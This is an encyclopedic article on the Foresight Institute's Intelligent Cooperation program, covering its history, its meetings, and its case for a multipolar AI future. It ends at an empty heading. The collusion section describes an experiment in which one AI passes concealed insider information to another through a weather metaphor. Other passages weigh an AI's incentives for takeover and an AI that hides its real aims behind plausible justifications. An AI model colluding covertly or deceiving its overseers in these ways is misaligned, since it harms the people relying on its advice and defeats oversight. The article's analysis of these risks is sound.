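# Foresight Institute's Intelligent Cooperation program

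## What is the Intelligent Cooperation program, and who set it up?

Intelligent Cooperation is a program of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, on technologies that help people cooperate voluntarily and that may eventually bring AI systems into the same arrangements. The program centres on a seminar group of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, most of them from computing, cryptography and economics. In *Intelligent Cooperation*, Foresight's report on the group's 2021 talks, Aaron King lists four subjects for the group: what is good about systems of voluntary cooperation, which technologies strengthen them, what threatens them, and how to extend them to other intelligences. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president until October 2026, directed the program and shaped it with Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist, and Christine Peterson, one of Foresight's founders. Foresight's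 early material also calls the program Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation. Almost all the available information about the program's history comes from Foresight itself.

A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement, usually on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. Cryptocommerce is Foresight's word for trade and contracts that rely on cryptography instead of a trusted intermediary such as a bank. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems and human actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, a single decision-making authority, human or AI, with no effective rival. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want a multipolar future, and most of their joint work is about how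 to keep it peaceful.

Foresight's original purpose was to support nanotechnology, the precise control of the structure of matter. K. Eric Drexler, Peterson and James C. Bennett founded it. Its own pages give different founding years, 1986 in the staff biography *Allison Duettmann* and 1987 in the notes to a podcast episode with Miller.

### The 2017 paper

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* links Foresight's work on molecules to its work on AI. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann wrote it for a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at UCLA on 27–29 March 2017. They treat biological attacks and today's cyberattacks as early and partial forms of what advanced nanotechnology and AGI, respectively, could make possible. (They use AGI in a stronger sense than usual, for AI that exceeds human level in all intellectual tasks.) On this view, a world safe against the later danger would already be safe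 against the earlier one. They distrust centralised solutions and regard trustworthy computer security as a precondition for everything else they propose.

They argue that most of the techniques for building largely secure systems have existed since the 1960s and 1970s but were not widely adopted, and that a multi-trillion-dollar software economy already rests on foundations nobody can secure. A small firm has little reason to pay for better ones because attackers go after bigger targets, and by the time the firm is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. They hope for what they call a genetic takeover, in which secure systems grow up alongside the old ones, as personal computers did beside mainframes, until the old ones fall out of use. They list half a dozen such projects and concede that none was yet widely used.

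Peterson and colleagues disagree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AGI. Bostrom's main worry in *Superintelligence* (2014) was that one system would suddenly improve itself, take over, and pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, so that safety would depend on choosing the right goal. Peterson and colleagues reply that civilization is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler published in 1988, which imagines putting something in a box, passing problems and rewards through a window, and seeing what it can solve. A box of algae and fish solves very little, a person solves more, and an industrial civilization solves vastly more than any person. Civilization has no single goal, but to the extent that its members deal with one another voluntarily, it tends, imperfectly, toward changes that leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Peterson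 and colleagues would rather strengthen that tendency than design a replacement for it. They argue that if people can control what the first AGI does, people should use that control to release many AGIs that serve different owners and hold one another in check.

That last step is the weakest in the paper. A laboratory can choose a goal for its own system, but spreading comparable systems among rivals at the same moment would require it to give up its lead, and the paper offers it no reason to. A version of this problem recurs in the paper's discussion of nanotechnology, which proposes an open, decentralised monitoring network that all the powers would switch on together. The paper admits that whichever side finished its preparations first might strike before the others were ready, and says, "We see no simple answer to this challenge." The finished network would also hold an effective monopoly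 of force, which is an odd result for a paper that criticises centralisation, even if many parties share the controls and watch one another.

### Three strategy meetings

Later in 2017 Foresight began to put these questions to outsiders. On 10 August it brought 22 people together in San Francisco, including researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Some researchers had started to expect AGI sooner, which made policy responses seem more urgent. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann 2017), the first of three Foresight white papers with that title, reports estimates of 0 to 80 years until AGI. The estimates of zero came from people who already counted civilization as a superintelligence or thought a primitive AGI already existed, so the range reflects different definitions as much as different forecasts.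 Many participants saw a significant probability of AGI in less than 25 years, and some chance of it in 5 to 10.

The group then turned from dates to three kinds of risk: weak cybersecurity, near-term uses of AI such as autonomous weapons and surveillance, and failure to cooperate on the way to AGI. Some doubted even the value of better security, arguing that a leading developer might hack a runner-up to gain time for safety work, which would be preferable to a shooting war. Others replied that such an attack could itself be destabilising.

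They also disagreed about how many contenders for AGI would be safest. Those who wanted several argued that extreme concentrations of power lead to corruption. Others worried that a world of many powers is stable only while defence is stronger than offence, because otherwise anyone with a brief technical advantage has a reason to attack before a rival gets one. A single leader would have room to slow down for safety, but rivals would have strong incentives to threaten it. Duettmann records no consensus at the meeting, but the Intelligent Cooperation program later took the multipolar side.

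Another idea was that states could bind themselves to an AI treaty with a smart contract that would automatically release a state's national secrets if it broke the treaty. Duettmann also describes the objection that such a contract would invite hacking and could be triggered by mistake, much like the doomsday machine of Cold War theory.

In a survey, 72% of respondents voted to devote the 2018 meeting to coordination on the path toward AGI, especially among the great powers. About fifty people took part. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) justify the choice by arguing that coordination could allow more time for hard problems in ethics, computer security and technical alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend). Developers in a race will cut corners on these problems. They recommend that governments and companies begin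 with low-stakes issues, so that habits and channels exist when the stakes rise, and that experts build enough mutual trust to coordinate quickly in a crisis. They also recommend wider use of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of its security, and outreach to sympathetic people in cryptocurrency, both of which anticipate the later program. They warn that their own perspective is mostly Western and that Chinese and Western readers may not mean the same thing by "good AI". The participant list supports the warning about perspective, since it has only one person from an institution in China, Dekai Wu of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, for a meeting largely about the United States and China.

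The third meeting, on 20 June 2019, was meant to produce concrete strategies. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) summarises sessions that varied widely in ambition. Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI pointed out that Chinese and foreign organisations had no mechanism for reducing AI risk together, and proposed an initiative to build one. Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative wanted developers to earn blockchain tokens for documenting how they train their systems, so that others could spot a runaway project from a sudden jump in tokens.

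Peterson, Miller and Duettmann held a session to discuss a book draft called *Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation*. *Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation* argued for secure computing as the base on which diverse human and software agents could deal with one another voluntarily, and against any takeover by a singleton. The seminars' organising idea was therefore circulating well before they began. At the same meeting, the economist Robin Hanson chaired a discussion of futures with many AIs and no dominant one. His group challenged this idea, asking whether humans would lose influence in such a world, whether it could stay peaceful, and whether competition might erode what humans value over several generations.

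### From book draft to seminar group

A fourth strategy meeting was scheduled for 20 March 2020 in San Francisco (Foresight Institute, 2019). The pandemic moved Foresight's programs online that year. Foresight's list of recordings shows Miller, Peterson and Duettmann speaking about "Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation" on 26 March and about voluntary cooperation versus top-down control on 30 March. These may have been one-off talks, so they aren't evidence of a standing group.

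The group started in 2021. At the introductory session, which James Risberg summarised for Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*, the organisers planned monthly meetings with talks based on chapters of the draft. They hoped to attract people working on decentralised technologies and offer them "support both moral and material". Peterson worried that surveillance was becoming cheap enough to stop freedom movements before they started. Miller called the world's software "insecurable" and expected automated AI hacking tools before long. He thought blockchains might produce sturdier systems because attackers destroy the weak ones quickly. When someone asked where smart contracts were already in use, the answer was so far mainly decentralised finance and digital collectibles.

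The date of that session is uncertain. King gives 18 May 2021 but places it before talks by Hanson and Miller that he dates to 8 February. A Foresight Institute newsletter uses the same order, and Foresight's page for the recording gives no date. The content suggests the session took place early in the year, because the speakers welcomed people to the group, broadly reviewed the year, and discussed the SolarWinds hack, which had come to light in December 2020. The session may have taken place in January or early February, with Foresight publishing the recording on 18 May. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than a welcome meeting held three months after the talks began.

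It is also unclear how new the group was. Duettmann's biography on the recording page mentions private strategy groups on biotechnology, nanotechnology and computer science. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, describes her in an undated biography, *Allison Duettmann, M.S*, as leading a program called "Computer Science for Intelligent Cooperation". A computer science group may well have met before 2021 under a plainer name, but neither biography gives a starting date.

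### Who did what

Miller supplied much of the technical thinking. The biography in Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future Ch. 1,2*, a recording about the book that grew out of the draft, describes him as a pioneer of smart contracts and of agoric computing, in which programs on different machines trade as if in a market. He was the main designer of E, a programming language built on object capabilities. In such a language, code can affect only the things it holds references to, so a programmer can give it only the powers its task requires. Much of Intelligent Cooperation's hope for cooperation between parties who do not trust each other rests on this way of building software. Miller worked at Google when he co-wrote the 2017 paper and later became chief scientist of Agoric, a smart-contract company. He is a senior fellow at Foresight, where he co-chaired the 2019 session on the draft and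 gave one of the group's first talks.

Peterson is a link between the program and Foresight's earlier years. She is a former president of the institute and now a senior fellow, and she has led its technical workshops and its Feynman Prizes in nanotechnology. She writes about nanotechnology, longevity and computer security, and in 1998 she suggested the term "open source" for software. She was lead author of the 2017 paper, attended all three strategy meetings and opened the introductory seminar with Miller.

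Duettmann did most of the organising. She holds a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, where she focused on AI safety, according to a conference biography, CoinDesk's *Allison Duettmann* (2023). The Lifeboat Foundation adds that her dissertation used natural language processing, the computer analysis of text, to construct a moral framework for AGI. In the 2017 paper, however, she and her co-authors advise against making safety wait for answers to moral questions of that kind. She joined Foresight in 2015. It is less clear when she became president. An undated Foresight notice announces an earlier president, Julia Bossmann, and Duettmann had the title by the time she signed the introduction to King's report.

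By 2023, Duettmann ran Foresight's groups on molecular machines, biotechnology, neurotechnology and space, and its fellowships and prizes, as well as directing Intelligent Cooperation. For the AI work, she hosted invitation-only meetings and wrote or led the white papers on them. She also helped start a grant program for AI safety and a prize for computer security. She stepped down as president and chief executive in October 2026 and now sits on the board of directors, according to the current version of Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*, which doesn't list a successor.

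## What does the program mean by voluntary cooperation, and how could it make AI safer?

The program calls cooperation voluntary when each party enters an arrangement because it expects to be better off, or at least no worse off, than without it. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think that agents with very different goals can live peacefully on those terms, and that AI systems could too. Miller presented the core of the argument in a talk to the seminar group in February 2021, and the three developed it in their book *Gaming the Future* (2022). In a simplified online version of the book, Duettmann (2024) credits Miller and Drexler with working out the key ideas.

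### Agreement without shared values

People already disagree about what a good future would be, and their descendants may disagree more. Hanson, who spoke at the same session as Miller, argued that people keep the peace through norms and laws rather than shared values. He thought norms and laws would probably hold up better in the long run than any attempt to stop values from changing.

Miller then offered a diagram, described in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, in which a dot marks the present state of the world. Alice wants the dot to move up and Bob wants it to move right, so any move up and to the right suits them both. An outcome is Pareto-preferred to the present one if at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off. Nobody has a reason to resist such a change, so Alice and Bob can reach it by agreement.

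Other moves would help Alice more than they hurt Bob. If she gains ten and he loses two, the total goes up, but Bob will still fight the change. Alice expects him to fight, Bob expects her to prepare for it, and attacking begins to look safer to each of them than waiting to be attacked. In this situation, called first-strike instability, fear alone can start a war. Miller gives the Cold War as an example.

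Adding Alice's gains to Bob's losses also requires a common scale, and Miller doubts that one will exist when some of the parties are AI systems quite unlike humans. He would instead rely on revealed preferences, the rankings that an agent's choices imply. The agent's values don't have to be humanlike, as long as its actions show its goals. Without a common scale, nobody can say whether a change is good on balance, but Alice and Bob can each still say whether they prefer it to the present.

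A deal can be Pareto-preferred and still fail. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten coins, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. A nine-to-one split is better than refusal for both players, yet people often refuse it, and refusing may be wise for someone who expects to play again. Miller allows for this and expects most deals to fall in the middle of the Pareto-preferred region, where neither side takes nearly everything. A participant asked how unequal bargaining power would change the diagram, and the notes record only that such diagrams would be interesting to see. This leaves a gap, because the Pareto test takes the starting point as given, so a party strong enough to make "no deal" very unpleasant can get consent to almost anything.

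Miller calls civilization's drift toward Pareto-preferred outcomes "Paretotropism", by analogy with plants growing toward light. He had stopped using Drexler's word "paretotopia" because it suggests a final state that people could reach. His main evidence is the fall in extreme poverty. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025) reports that about nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day around 1820, and about one in ten in 2015. These figures show that living standards improved, but they don't separate the effect of voluntary trade from that of public health, compulsory schooling or the states that enforced the contracts.

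### Making a deal safe to enter

Even when Alice and Bob want the same deal, one of them may have to go first. If Bob pays before Alice delivers, she can keep the money and not deliver. Bob foresees this and doesn't pay, so the trade they both wanted doesn't happen. Miller describes escrow, reputation, contracts and the rule of law as ways to solve this problem, and blockchains as a new set of tools for building such solutions.

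Duettmann describes the history of these bridges as a series of additions. Property let a farmer swap a cow for fruit on the spot. Contracts let her take the fruit now and promise the cow for tomorrow. Once people treated the promise as property, its holder could trade it to a third neighbour for grain. Money later spared people from negotiating such chains of trades. Smart contracts would continue the series by letting strangers make binding promises where no court would help them.

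An invented example shows how a deposit can remove the incentive to cheat. Two traders gain 3 each if both perform and 0 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the victim loses 2. Now suppose that each trader first deposits 3 in a smart contract, which pays a cheater's deposit to the other trader. The table gives one trader's result.

| | The other performs | The other cheats |
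|---|---|---|
| Perform, no deposit | 3 | −2 |
| Cheat, no deposit | 5 | 0 |
| Perform, with deposits | 3 | 1 |
| Cheat, with deposits | 2 | 0 |

Without deposits, a trader earns more by cheating whatever the other does, so two sensible traders end up with nothing. Deposits reverse this, so that performing earns more in either case (3 against 2 if the other trader performs, and 1 against 0 if the other cheats). They do so without making either trader more honest or more concerned for the other. Any deposit above 2 would have the same effect, because a trader gains 2 by cheating.

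All this assumes that someone can tell who cheated. Suppose a judge catches a cheat with probability *p* and wrongly punishes an honest trader with probability *q*. A deposit of size *d* makes honesty pay only if (*p* − *q*) × *d* is greater than 2. If the judge catches 80% of cheats and wrongly punishes 10% of honest traders, a deposit of 3 is just enough. If the judge catches only 70% of cheats, the deposit has to be above 3.33, and if the judge decides by tossing a coin, no deposit is large enough.

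The seminar group took up this problem in May 2021, in a session on what it called split contracts. Chip Morningstar of Agoric drew on his experience with AMIX, an early online service. According to King's summary, people buying and selling information needed contracts that were partly automatic and partly open to human interpretation. A machine could check whether a report arrived on Tuesday, but a person had to judge whether it was any good.

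Federico Ast described one way to supply the person. His company, Kleros, sends disputes to anonymous jurors who have each staked tokens, and a juror who votes against the majority loses the stake. This applies the deposit scheme to the judges, and it has the same detection problem, because Kleros can observe only whether a juror agrees with the others, not whether the juror is right. Jurors therefore earn money by predicting one another's votes. That will often lead them to the truth, since the truth is an obvious thing to agree on, but it gives them no reason to defend an unpopular verdict or to study a hard case more closely than the other jurors will.

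Deals among many people are also difficult because everyone hopes that others will pay. The economist Alex Tabarrok told the group about dominant assurance contracts, in which people pledge money to a shared project on condition that enough others do the same. If the campaign falls short, its organiser pays the pledgers a bonus. In an experiment he reported, these bonuses raised the success rate by 20 to 50%. Someone who is sure that the project will go ahead anyway can still save money by staying out, so the method works best when each pledge might decide the outcome.

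### From traders to AI systems

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, applies the argument to a possible AGI singleton. A rival government that thinks one laboratory's system is about to take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. If the takeover succeeds, everyone faces Bostrom's problem of choosing the right goal, which people don't agree on. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would avoid both dangers by bringing AI systems into the institutions that already let humans with different aims work together.

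They imagine many specialised systems, each depending on others for most of what it needs. Each system then has a reason to keep to the rules, because doing so is how it gets other systems to work for it. Their model is the U.S. Constitution, which gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another. They accept that this slows government, but think the delay is worth it if it prevents tyranny.

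The equivalent in software is the principle of least authority, under which each component gets only the access its task requires. This is the idea behind Miller's language E. The Foresight essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses seL4 as its example. An attacker who takes over one component of a system built on seL4 gets only that component's permissions. Autonomous systems secured with seL4 withstood attackers in a challenge run by DARPA, the U.S. military research agency. An AI assistant that books travel could similarly have access to only a calendar and a small budget.

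The proof behind seL4 covers the isolation between components, but not whether someone was wise to grant a permission or what an AI system might persuade a person to do through a channel it is allowed to use. The book therefore lists other ways for a person to direct an agent: choosing it carefully, inspecting how it works, explaining the request, rewarding good work and monitoring the results. These are supposed to make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, a reward can discourage an agent from misusing a permission it needs.

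The essay also suggests that personal AI assistants could make deals easier by reducing the work of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. It describes a method by Andrew Trask for training an encrypted neural network. The owner can send the network to another organisation, which can train it on that organisation's own data but can't steal it. A human keeps the key to the network's predictions and can decide which to unlock. The method isn't yet practical for large systems, and the essay suggests starting in fields such as health care, where privacy law may rule out the alternatives.

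Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics at the University of Toronto, raised a harder problem at a seminar in September 2021. No contract can list everything that matters, so human contracts often use vague words like "reasonable" and "best effort". A hired worker avoids knocking things over while crossing a room, even though the contract never mentions them, because the worker can imagine what an onlooker would think. Hadfield told AI builders that their systems would need something like these norms. The book agrees and acknowledges that they will be difficult to build. The need for such norms is awkward for an argument that began by doing without shared values, since Alice and Bob may want different things, but their contract works partly because they have a similar idea of what counts as cheating.

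### Would a much stronger AI keep trading?

The deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating, and somebody has to be able to collect it. An AI system that could take over the world would gain more from doing so than any deposit could cover, and nobody could collect the deposit. Human behavior gives little reason to expect such a system to cooperate anyway, since humans clear forests without negotiating with the animals that live there.

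The book's first reply is comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything still gains by specialising and trading for the rest. The principle is sound, but it compares trade only with no trade, not with theft, and it sets no lower limit on what the weaker party earns. If an AI system could produce more than a person does with the land and energy that keep that person alive, it would gain by taking that land and energy.

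The better reply is to prevent any system from getting that strong. In *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of Foresight Institute's book, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson write that existing arrangements must be worth more to future minds than a gamble on overthrowing them. Suppose a system gets 10 by keeping the rules, 100 from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. It will keep the rules only while its chance of success is below 10%. Better deals raise that threshold and better defences lower the chance of success, so the scheme needs both. The peace therefore depends on a balance of power, and consent can help keep it only while that balance lasts. *Iterate the Game* concedes that AI carries a risk of winner-take-all outcomes.

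Duettmann hopes that the other parties would act together to restore a lost balance. Her precedent is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and gave outside powers the duty to defend the settlement. She names Spain and France as the guarantors, but they were France and Sweden. Within a few decades, Louis XIV's France was seizing territory in the empire it had promised to protect. Any guarantor strong enough to keep the peace, including an AI system, could also break it.

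Even a stable balance might turn out badly for humans. At Foresight's 2019 meeting, Hanson's group asked whether competition would erode what people value. The last chapter accepts that unregulated competition may drive most future activity down to subsistence, the level at which a worker earns just enough to keep going. But it argues that subsistence need not involve suffering, because a miserable mind has no obvious advantage at knowledge work, and that pockets of surplus far larger than today's whole world could remain. This offers some reassurance about the welfare of future minds, but little about whether humans would own any of the surplus.

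### Harm to outsiders, and collusion

Alice and Bob can both gain from a deal that hurts Carol. Kate Sills, then at Agoric, gave the seminar group a mild example. If Alice starts selling the right to use a trading card on Mondays only, every other buyer in the market has to check whether a seller is offering a whole card or only limited rights to one. Sills said this is why courts let people put nearly anything in a contract but allow only a few forms of property. She thought careful design of digital tokens could prevent such problems.

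Pollution is a more serious case, and so is a dangerous AI system that a company sells to a willing customer. Miller acknowledged in his talk that his diagram depends on the parties being independent of one another. Duettmann answers that people should look for new voluntary arrangements before they resort to force, since a failed experiment does less damage than a failed revolution. She points to Swiss villages in the canton of Valais, where everyone may use a common stream in return for a few days of maintenance each year. She acknowledges that these communities are small and that mountains keep strangers out. Andrew McAfee of MIT had told the group that pollution declined because of public awareness and government measures such as the Clean Air Act. That law did not require each polluter's consent. Duettmann allows in a footnote that some exceptions to voluntarism are justified.

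AI systems might also cooperate with one another against people. The AI chapter describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. The researchers told it that it could talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. This meant little to human readers, but a second AI system understood the hint and changed its investment advice.

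The essay suggests that openness might make cooperation between AI systems easier to check. It cites work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on agents that can read each other's source code. Such an agent can determine in advance how another will respond, so it may cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. But the same ability would help two systems commit to a plan that harms humans, and few humans could follow the code well enough to notice. One reader of the essay suggested that AI systems of unrelated design would be less likely to collude, which would make several independent developers safer than one. That seems right, but developers who copy one another's methods and train on much the same data may still produce similar systems.

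### One power or many

Having many powerful actors also means more people could cause a catastrophe. For example, if each of 1,000 groups independently has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing an engineered plague in a given year, the risk of at least one release that year is about 9.5%. With ten groups, it is about 0.1%. The writer David Brin called this danger "small kills all" in a discussion with the group, and said that Chinese intellectuals use it to justify a society run from the top.

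Brin replied that such societies are stable but stupid, because nobody can correct the people in charge. He would have citizens watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch them. To keep this from becoming a tyranny of busybodies, he would rely on a culture that dislikes nosiness more than eccentricity. Duettmann's version resembles the monitoring network of the 2017 paper, with cryptography to protect privacy. Either approach might expose a plot in time, but wouldn't help much if one person can do the damage before anyone has looked. The case for many powers is therefore weaker for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, where a victim can often repair the system.

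*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also lists this risk, along with constant takeover attempts and traps in which everyone's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. It then describes the dangers of a single power. One authority could permanently impose its values on the world, its top positions would attract ruthless people, and a single error or theft could be disastrous. A single organisation would also test its systems less thoroughly than many rivals and users would, and could more easily be fooled by a deceptive AI. The essay adds that concentrated power has historically gone with totalitarianism and genocide. That record is relevant, but it comes from states that had neighbours, to which people could flee and which could sometimes intervene. A world government would have no neighbours, so it might be worse than those states, or it might be less brutal because it would have no foreign enemies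 to fear.

Some of the essay's remedies also conflict with each other. It recommends giving the public earlier and fuller access to AI models so that more people can find the models' flaws, but earlier access would also help the people described in the first item on its list of risks. Duettmann discussed the same choice in *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode whose first 25 minutes are mostly about centralised and decentralised AI and the risks of the decentralised kind.

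The essay concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that multipolar scenarios are underexplored. It leaves open whether they are safer or more likely than those dominated by a single power. Enormous computing requirements favour a few large developers, while cheaper models and open releases help many small ones. Timing also matters because small actors need years to catch up, and the essay starts from forecasts that something close to AGI is only two to five years away.

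## How are the seminars, recordings and tracks organised?

The program consists mainly of online talks by invited speakers, each followed by a group discussion. James Risberg and Aaron King wrote summaries, which often included the audience's questions, and Foresight published the summaries and recordings for free. In 2021, Foresight told its newsletter readers that they had to become members to take part live. On a later page about the seminars, it offers subsidised membership to people who can't afford the usual donation.

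The group planned to meet monthly but soon met more often. King covers 27 sessions dated between February and November 2021, or nearly three a month. Some of these dates may be when Foresight posted the recordings, as seems to have happened with the introductory session. Most sessions had one main speaker, but one on prediction markets had six. Some participants also sought help from the group. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* summarises a short talk in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre presented agreements that reveal the signatories' names only if enough people sign, which might protect whistleblowers. He then asked for introductions to expert cryptographers.

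### The talks of 2021

King's report has 30 entries, counting the introduction, because three sessions had two talks each. Only three entries have AI in the title. Twelve summaries mention blockchains, cryptocurrencies or tokens, and most of the others concern markets, law or government. Two talks were about extraterrestrial civilizations. The economist Vernon Smith spoke about how buyers and sellers discover prices. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, spoke about publishing records of official meetings. Daniel Ellsberg argued that American nuclear planning still assumed it was better to strike first than second, which is the instability that worries Miller.

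Some talks without AI in the title also discussed it. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute contrasted letting AI govern people with using it to improve institutions that people still run. Peter Norvig of Google gave one of the three talks with AI in the title, but it was mostly about his AI textbook and how the field had changed since 1990. In the discussion, he said that a robot takeover was not a critical problem and that he worried more about unintended effects and cheap surveillance. He also compared AI systems to corporations and governments, which are nonhuman entities that people already live with and can only partly predict, but he warned that AI could change much faster. His comparison resembles Miller's view of civilization as a superintelligence. His warning is a problem for that view, because the institutions Miller wants to extend to AI developed over centuries.

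Zhu Xiaohu of the Center for Safe AGI gave another of the three talks, on "ontological anti-crisis" and AI safety. An ontological crisis occurs when a person or machine finds that its picture of reality is wrong, so its goals may no longer refer to anything. Zhu wanted to use the opposite phenomenon to make AGI safer, but King doesn't explain how in the two-sentence entry. The group spent most of its first year on cooperation among humans, and Gillian Hadfield's talk is the only one in the 2021 report whose summary discusses AI alignment in any detail.

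### Hadfield on contracts and norms

In Foresight Institute's *Incomplete Contracts & AI Alignment*, Hadfield extended her point about incomplete contracts to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system through rewards and penalties. Economists once hoped to control a worker with a contract that covered every contingency. She argued that specifying the right reward for every situation is the same impossible job, because a robot carrying boxes across a room may meet obstacles that nobody thought to list. She therefore wanted builders to ask how AI systems could fit into human institutions that already work, instead of which values to put into the systems.

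Those institutions rely heavily on punishment by third parties, from a raised eyebrow to a prison sentence. One participant suggested that an AI system could guess what might upset people, as a child guesses what might upset its mother. Hadfield liked the comparison and said that a system should be unsure what might bring a penalty, and therefore cautious. She complained that developers had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to predict the next word without learning what people thought when they read it. Developers have since made human ratings a routine part of training. These supply some of the missing information, though a paid rater's score is a poor substitute for a community's reaction.

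Another participant asked whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions before anyone gives them authority. Hadfield thought justification was a better goal than explanation. People ask judges for reasons that fit the way their community makes decisions, rather than an account of what happened in their brains, and then check whether those reasons are consistent. This works fairly well for judges, who share a training and face appeals. It is less reassuring for an AI system that might be hiding its aims, because the system could give excellent reasons for a decision it had made on other grounds. Detecting this would also require an explanation of what caused the decision.

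### Heiser on seL4

Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney founded the research group that created seL4, the program's favourite example of secure software. seL4 is a microkernel, a small piece of software that runs between a computer's hardware and its other software and controls which programs can reach which resources. King reports in *SeL4* that its proof of correctness is over a million lines long and that manufacturers use the kernel in cars, aircraft, defence and space systems. The proof shows that the kernel's source code matches an abstract description of what the kernel should do, and that the binary code the processor runs matches the source code. Further proofs cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that one program can't read, alter or block access to another's data without permission.

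Which proofs apply depends on the processor. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the security proofs and the proof about the binary code for the 64-bit RISC-V architecture. For x86-64, which most desktop computers and servers use, it lists only functional correctness, meaning that the source code does what the description requires. Heiser's own list of remaining work included lower costs and "time protection", which would stop a program from learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. The cost matters because Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had blamed the slow spread of secure systems on economics rather than on a lack of knowledge.

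### Tabarrok on refund bonuses

Tabarrok asked the group to imagine a town that will flood unless enough people stack sandbags. Some stay at home because they expect others to do the work, and some because they fear that nobody else will come. The mayor can remove the fear by promising to start only if enough people arrive. If the mayor instead promises to start only if everyone comes, nobody can leave the work to others either, but the whole town may still stay at home. Economists have long doubted that markets can solve such problems. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that each person gains by understating how much a public good is worth to them.

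As in the mayor's first promise, crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter refund everyone if a campaign misses its target. In Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), which links to the Foresight talk, Tabarrok explains why good projects still fail. A person who expects others not to contribute has no reason to contribute either, and the others can reason the same way. His dominant assurance contract adds a bonus for contributors if the campaign fails.

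For example, suppose a project needs $10 from each of ten neighbours and is worth $15 to each of them. Without a bonus, a neighbour who expects the campaign to fail gets nothing whether or not she pledges. With a $1 bonus, she gains $1 by pledging if the campaign fails and $5 if it succeeds, so pledging is better in both cases.

Tabarrok tested the idea in laboratory games with real money. According to Foresight's summary of the talk, every kind of refund bonus raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, report an increase of 50% or more. These figures may describe much the same effect, since a rise of 20 percentage points from, say, 40% to 60% is a 50% increase. King's "20-50%" probably mixes the two measures.

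In theory every campaign succeeds, so the organiser never has to pay the bonus, but in laboratory experiments organisers paid it about a third of the time. Cason and colleagues found that offering bonuses only to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone and cost less, and that the bonuses could pay for themselves.

One participant objected that people might back a bad project just to get the bonus. Tabarrok agreed, and said others could then end up paying for something they didn't want. He also acknowledged that his subjects were already in the laboratory and had little else to do, whereas a real contributor has to find and judge a campaign. He asked the group for contacts at crowdfunding companies so that he could run a field experiment. The tests he cites in his August 2026 post are still laboratory experiments.

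### Bounties, fellows and the book club

Foresight also ran what it called a "bountied brainstorm", in which participants could pose open questions, answer other people's and vote on the best answers. It paid for each contribution and for the winners. One question asked what it would take to secure civilization's computer infrastructure, and another asked which cooperative arrangements might be possible with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Voting favors answers that other participants like, so it works better for collecting suggestions than for deciding which are right.

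Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Launch 2022* summarises the meeting that opened the group's second year. The group now covered machine learning and quantum computing as well as cryptography, and the organisers wanted more meetings in person. Ten Foresight fellows reported on their work, three of whom, Primavera De Filippi, Christine Lemmer-Webber and Jazear Brooks, had also spoken at the 2021 seminars. The fellowship is a one-year program for early-career scientists, engineers and innovators. According to Foresight Institute's *Secure AI*, seven fellows now work on secure AI each year.

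The organisers also announced a book club on *Gaming the Future*, to start in March 2022, but the weekly meetings seem to have begun later. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller invited paid subscribers to discuss the book with them chapter by chapter on Sundays in May and June. Each week they set a challenge question with a bounty on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that uses cryptocurrency, and the winner's ideas could go into the book. Foresight released some of the sessions as podcasts. The economist David Friedman was the guest in *Gaming the Future, Chapter 4*, on the chapter about voluntary cooperation. For the chapter on AI, Foresight invited Steve Omohundro, then an AI researcher at Facebook, and Trent McConaghy, who was building a network for sharing AI data privately.

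### Tech trees

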